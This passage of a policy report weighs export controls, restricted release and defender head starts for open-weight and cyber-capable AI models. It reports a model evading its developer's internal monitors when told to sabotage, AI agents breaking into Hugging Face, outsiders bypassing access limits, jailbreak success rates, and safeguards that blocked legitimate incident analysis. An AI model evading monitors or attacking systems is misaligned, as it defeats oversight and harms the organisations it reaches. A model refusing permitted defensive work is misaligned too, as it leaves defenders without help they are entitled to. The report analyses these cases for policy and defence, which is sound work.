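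*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control and concludes that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The June order required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A similar order couldn't disable open weights that people had already downloaded. But a government can still restrict the chips that a developer trains on, review a model before its developer publishes it, or act against companies that host it and businesses that use it.

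American law does little to restrict the release of open weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for weights but covered only closed models, as an article in Just Security explains. The government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licensing system for publication would also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech too, but wants any such system to include protections for speech either way.

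The US government has concentrated on Chinese models. By the summer, according to Lawfare, the administration was considering export restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned sanctions. In October the government published an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

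These proposals are mostly about dependence on China. If American agencies stop using DeepSeek's models, they avoid any hidden flaws, but an extortion gang can still use the models. Restrictions on American hosts would inconvenience criminals a little by making them rent servers elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the House report vague about the security risks to American businesses and notes that the firms the report examined already took sensible precautions. DoorDash, for instance, treats everything the models produce as untrusted.

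The committees want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It would provide public computing power and "lawful access" to leading closed models for training, which amounts to authorised distillation. This is the committees' most constructive idea, because it would give American businesses an alternative to Chinese models that cost as little as a thirtieth as much per token as American ones. But it could also make misuse by small groups easier, since terrorists could download the new models too. A pre-release review would limit that danger, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that any American review of AI risks should cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. However, such a review would bind only American developers, and the strongest open models come from China.

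### The case for leaving open models alone

In a letter of July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged governments not to ban them. Their main argument, according to CBS News, is that attackers will have advanced AI either way, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run themselves. Dario Amodei did not sign the letter and replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

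Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Hugging Face's investigation shows that defenders sometimes need open models, but an American security team could have had the same help from a closed model that recognised its work as legitimate. The letter's argument is strongest for organisations that can't get special access to closed models.

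The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes a letter in which the investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies say that a ban on foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence" for small American firms, while their competitors abroad kept full access. The Atlantic Council adds that a ban would be hard to define, and asks whether it would cover a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a version of that model on a European server. It would rather see people who misuse AI prosecuted.

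The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger is that government will favour closed models and so harm innovation and liberty. It cites a January 2026 study that found open models achieved more than 90% of closed models' performance. This supports Cato's claim that open models are useful but undermines its claim that they pose no special security risk, because a model without lasting safeguards is more dangerous when it nearly matches the best models than when it is weak. Cato also attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude, but the agents responsible were OpenAI's.

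Restrictions on American models can also push customers towards Chinese ones. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days, helped Chinese developers and showed the world that Washington has a "kill switch". President Macron of France made a similar complaint at a summit that month, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the question as one of AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission. A country that values sovereignty has a good reason, unrelated to misuse, to want open models, and Washington's worries about hackers won't persuade it to give them up.

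These arguments are persuasive against a general ban but weaker against the narrower ban Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for models that match an expert virologist. Few start-ups need such a model, and defenders can get help with biology in other ways.

### China's draft export rules

China's government has the most influence over open weights because Chinese companies publish the strongest ones. It began to use that influence in 2026. By July, when Kimi K3 came out, officials were reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls on models, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

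On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's explanation that some of these technologies can write and modify malicious code by themselves, and could endanger humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of them. American supporters of nonproliferation make much the same argument.

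The draft would also restrict the core technology of large models that either have at least 2 trillion parameters and are trained on "important data", or rank among the world's ten best on measures such as performance and usage (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold.

But technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports that involve open-source AI would get automatic licences. As drafted, the rules might stop a company from selling a hacking tool abroad but let it publish a general-purpose model that is nearly as good at hacking. How officials define "open-source" and when they count a model as public will matter more than how many parameters the model has.

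Public consultation closed on 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal two days later. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register covered exports in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants the information to decide what to license. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but has chosen not to for now.

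That threat may have contributed to the restraint Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot showed in November. But it could easily weaken, because Beijing wants influence abroad and cheap open models help it gain that. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the American chip rule that same month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, so China's treatment of open models could become part of a trade dispute.

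### Which control stops whom

The table ranks the controls by how much they could reduce misuse by small groups and rival states combined. The times are rough judgements based on the measured lags and the chip calculation.

| Control | Actor it can stop | Time gained | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding dangerous weights before publication | Terrorists, gangs and individuals | Months if all the leading open developers do it, weeks or less if only one does | High that it affects these groups, low on the length |
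| Chip controls | Rival states and their companies | About 4 to 16 months if they halve or quarter computing power | Moderate that they cause some delay, low on its size |
| Weight security | Gangs now, intelligence services only at higher levels | Up to the whole lag, recently four to seven months | Moderate for gangs, low for states |
| Measures against distillation | Rival developers | Weeks, perhaps a few months | Low |
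| Bans on Chinese models in American agencies | None of these actors | None | High |

If the main concern is a hostile state, chip controls and weight security matter most, and publishing weights matters less because a large state can train its own model. The decision to publish weights matters most if the main concern is terrorists. Weight security protects against terrorists only while no comparable open model exists, so even if OpenAI guarded its model perfectly, that protection would end when another company published an equally capable model.

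## Restricted release and what defenders do with the delay

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can let only some customers use a dangerous ability. This is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get something comparable. In hacking, open-weight models have recently caught up in four to seven months, so defenders have about that long. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give defenders this head start in 2026.

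### How a developer divides its customers

Customers with privileged access often use the same weights as everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that limit what it does in hacking and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a system with more steps, which began on 10 August. OpenAI measured how often each version answered advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

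| Customer | Model | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue, for approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, for approved specialists | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the model itself still refused. It matters more for everyday defensive work, which the filters sometimes block by mistake.

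OpenAI requires applicants to prove who they are and sign a legal statement about how they will use the model, and it monitors them afterwards. Since 1 September it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device without which a stolen password is useless. The key can't stop an approved user from misusing or sharing their access, so OpenAI has to catch that through monitoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default for the same purpose.

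### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

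Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to secure their own products. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. The article lists 14 countries outside the United States, none in Africa or Latin America. Since October, any security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models.

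Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders got around the restriction on Mythos Preview in April, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had reportedly been using it since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

Vetting kept out most people but failed against a few outsiders who had an insider's help. A hostile intelligence service would probably do at least as well. Defenders lost their head start over other attackers in late August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. That model was about as good as Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into attacks.

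### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next model, Astra, to the public but withheld some of its abilities. On 1 September it put Astra in its highest category for hacking. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

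The standard version of Astra, released two days later, refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw (eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*). At first, only a handful of partners got its most advanced hacking functions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen this group and a security reason to keep it small. In November, OpenAI began offering a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

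It is hard to judge whether Astra's limits have held, because someone who gets around them has little reason to announce it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would get at least one answer 59% of the time, though a successful attack would take much more than one answer. The real chance of getting an answer should be lower, because OpenAI also filters requests and makes Astra more cautious with suspicious accounts.

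Monitoring may not catch an approved user who wants to hide an attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and such a user might be able to give it similar instructions.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The largest software companies used their head start to find and fix many flaws. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

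Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, did much worse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks, but this presumably excludes the slower repairs, which were still unfinished.

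Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard that counts flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of its figures for 22 May, so they can be compared with November's.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
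| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

More than five months after 22 May, maintainers had fixed at most 39% of the flaws reported by that date. The true share is probably lower, because the 629 fixes counted may include some for flaws reported later.

Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a finding. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% of those as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without outside review.

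Outsiders have questioned these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that people had fixed almost none of the flaws, and he objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's list of individual flaws nearly five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixes and the list 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity's company sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his figures against Anthropic's.

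The backlog is therefore less dangerous than it looks from the totals, but a few hundred fixes by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out was still a poor result.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster because they don't need to wait for volunteers. Business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which is weaker than Mythos but was available to anyone, so they didn't need to wait for access.

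AI can also write the fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and prepared fixes for 948 potential problems. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per problem. A volunteer still has to check that a fix breaks nothing else, but that takes less work than writing it.

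The same model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, about six months after Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in it. Some may have been in newly written code. Even so, securing a program against one generation of models doesn't secure it against the next, so defenders will need another head start each time.

### What is still exposed after four to seven months

A fix protects nobody until they install it. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 tracked how quickly organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be using. Once a fix was available, 85% of the flaws were still open after 30 days, half after 55 days and about 8% after a year. A curve through the last two points gives the share still open after *t* days:

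$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/55)^{0.68}}$$

The curve doesn't fit the slow first month, so the table uses Verizon's 30-day figure there. The table assumes defenders find the flaw on the day they get the new model. Someone who finds a flaw conventionally gives the software company 90 days before publishing it.

| When the fix is ready | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
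| Immediately | 30% | 18% |
| After two weeks | 33% | 19% |
| After 90 days | over 80% | 30% |
| Not within seven months | 100% | 100% |

The second and last rows both apply to the open-source flaws reported by 22 May. If maintainers had fixed 39% of them, all within two weeks, and users had installed the fixes at the pace Verizon measured, the average flaw would still have been open on about 70% of affected systems in early November.

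That figure is rough. Organisations may install fixes faster now than in 2024, but they prioritise flaws that attackers are already using, and few of the flaws here were among them. Browsers and phones that update themselves do much better than the table's figures. A flaw on a machine that attackers can't reach may do no harm.

Fixes also create a danger for anyone slow to install them. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack people who still have the old one. ExploitBench tests models on almost exactly this task. When capable open-weight models are available, releasing many fixes at once makes people who install them quickly safer but can leave others worse off for a while, because attackers no longer have to find the flaws themselves.

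Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggested in July that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for defenders against Mythos. That is plausible for Mozilla, which controls its own code and can send updates directly to its users, but too optimistic for a hospital whose scanner runs on old software or a volunteer with 50 unanswered reports.

### When safeguards lock out the defenders

Restrictions on a model can also hinder defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and completed in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model themselves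 also kept the attackers' data, including any passwords and keys, inside the company.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have also met high refusal rates from the leading models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face had. It probably does for organisations that have already passed the checks. A school that has never applied and discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not be able to wait for approval.

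The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits still leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models that don't refuse requests. In OpenAI's own test, Blue users got answers to only 2% of the advanced requests, which supports the complaint. Those who need to build attacks to test their own systems have to get access to Daybreak Red.

Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for having capable open-weight models, but a weaker one for releasing frontier models openly. GLM-5.2 lagged behind the best closed models in hacking but was good enough for the investigation. Defenders could therefore keep this benefit even if developers held back their strongest open models for some months.

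### Why biology needs years

Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists, so companies can restrict access in biology much as they do in hacking. Defenders gain less from a short delay, though, because biology has no real equivalent of a software update, which can repair a million computers overnight. People need a vaccine or a drug, which takes time to test, manufacture and deliver.

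Sellers of synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily and claim to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This protects less than it seems to, because a buyer needs only one seller that doesn't screen. If four in five sellers screened their orders, a buyer who picked five at random would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one that didn't.

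Synthetic DNA sellers that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In an experiment that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They and the software's makers spent most of a year improving it, but the improved versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

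The law has moved slowly as well. In 2024 the American government told scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to rewrite those rules, and they missed the deadline.

Detecting an outbreak early reduces the damage it does. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner lets officials respond when there are a sixteenth as many. Most laboratories test for known germs. Reading all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers can reveal an unfamiliar one, and American officials already sample passengers and aircraft wastewater at some airports. Covering a whole country takes laboratories, trained staff and money every year, including the many years when nothing happens.

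Medical countermeasures (vaccines and treatments) are slower still. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. It took until the autumn of 2021 for half of the world's people to receive a first dose. Even this pace was exceptionally fast, and it built on years of research into related viruses. A seven-month restriction that began on the same day as the vaccine work would have ended four months before the first authorisation.

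Vaccine developers can't start on a specific vaccine until they know the germ. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but only because governments prepared for that one disease over many years. Protective equipment works against any airborne germ, though a country still has to make and store it beforehand.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments need to prepare before developers build the dangerous models. The slow pace of earlier work supports this conclusion. A delay of some months could still be enough to pass a screening rule already drafted or to update screening software, but it does little for vaccines unless the research and the factories already exist.

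### Who is left unprotected

Delay helps defenders most when one company controls the software, employs people who can fix it and updates its customers' machines automatically, as with web browsers, phones and large online services. Delay helps much less with a town's water pumps or a hospital's older equipment, which are hard to update.

Schools, hospitals and small utilities mostly depend on suppliers to fix their software and often have nobody to install the fixes, so giving them Mythos would not solve their main problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, which should speed up the fixes but not their installation. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI has promised $1 billion to support security professionals who protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.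 A small water company with no security staff is unlikely to benefit unless someone applies on its behalf.

An organisation's location also matters. Hackers using AI have attacked health care in Argentina, which isn't on the published list of countries with Glasswing members.

The most useful measures for places like schools and clinics are often old ones. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, using safer default settings and keeping detailed logs, because these steps work even when a patch is late. No software patch would have helped the Greek government body that Vapor Panda attacked with old security keys. A regional government could pay one team to do this work for dozens of schools and clinics, and much of it would take only weeks.
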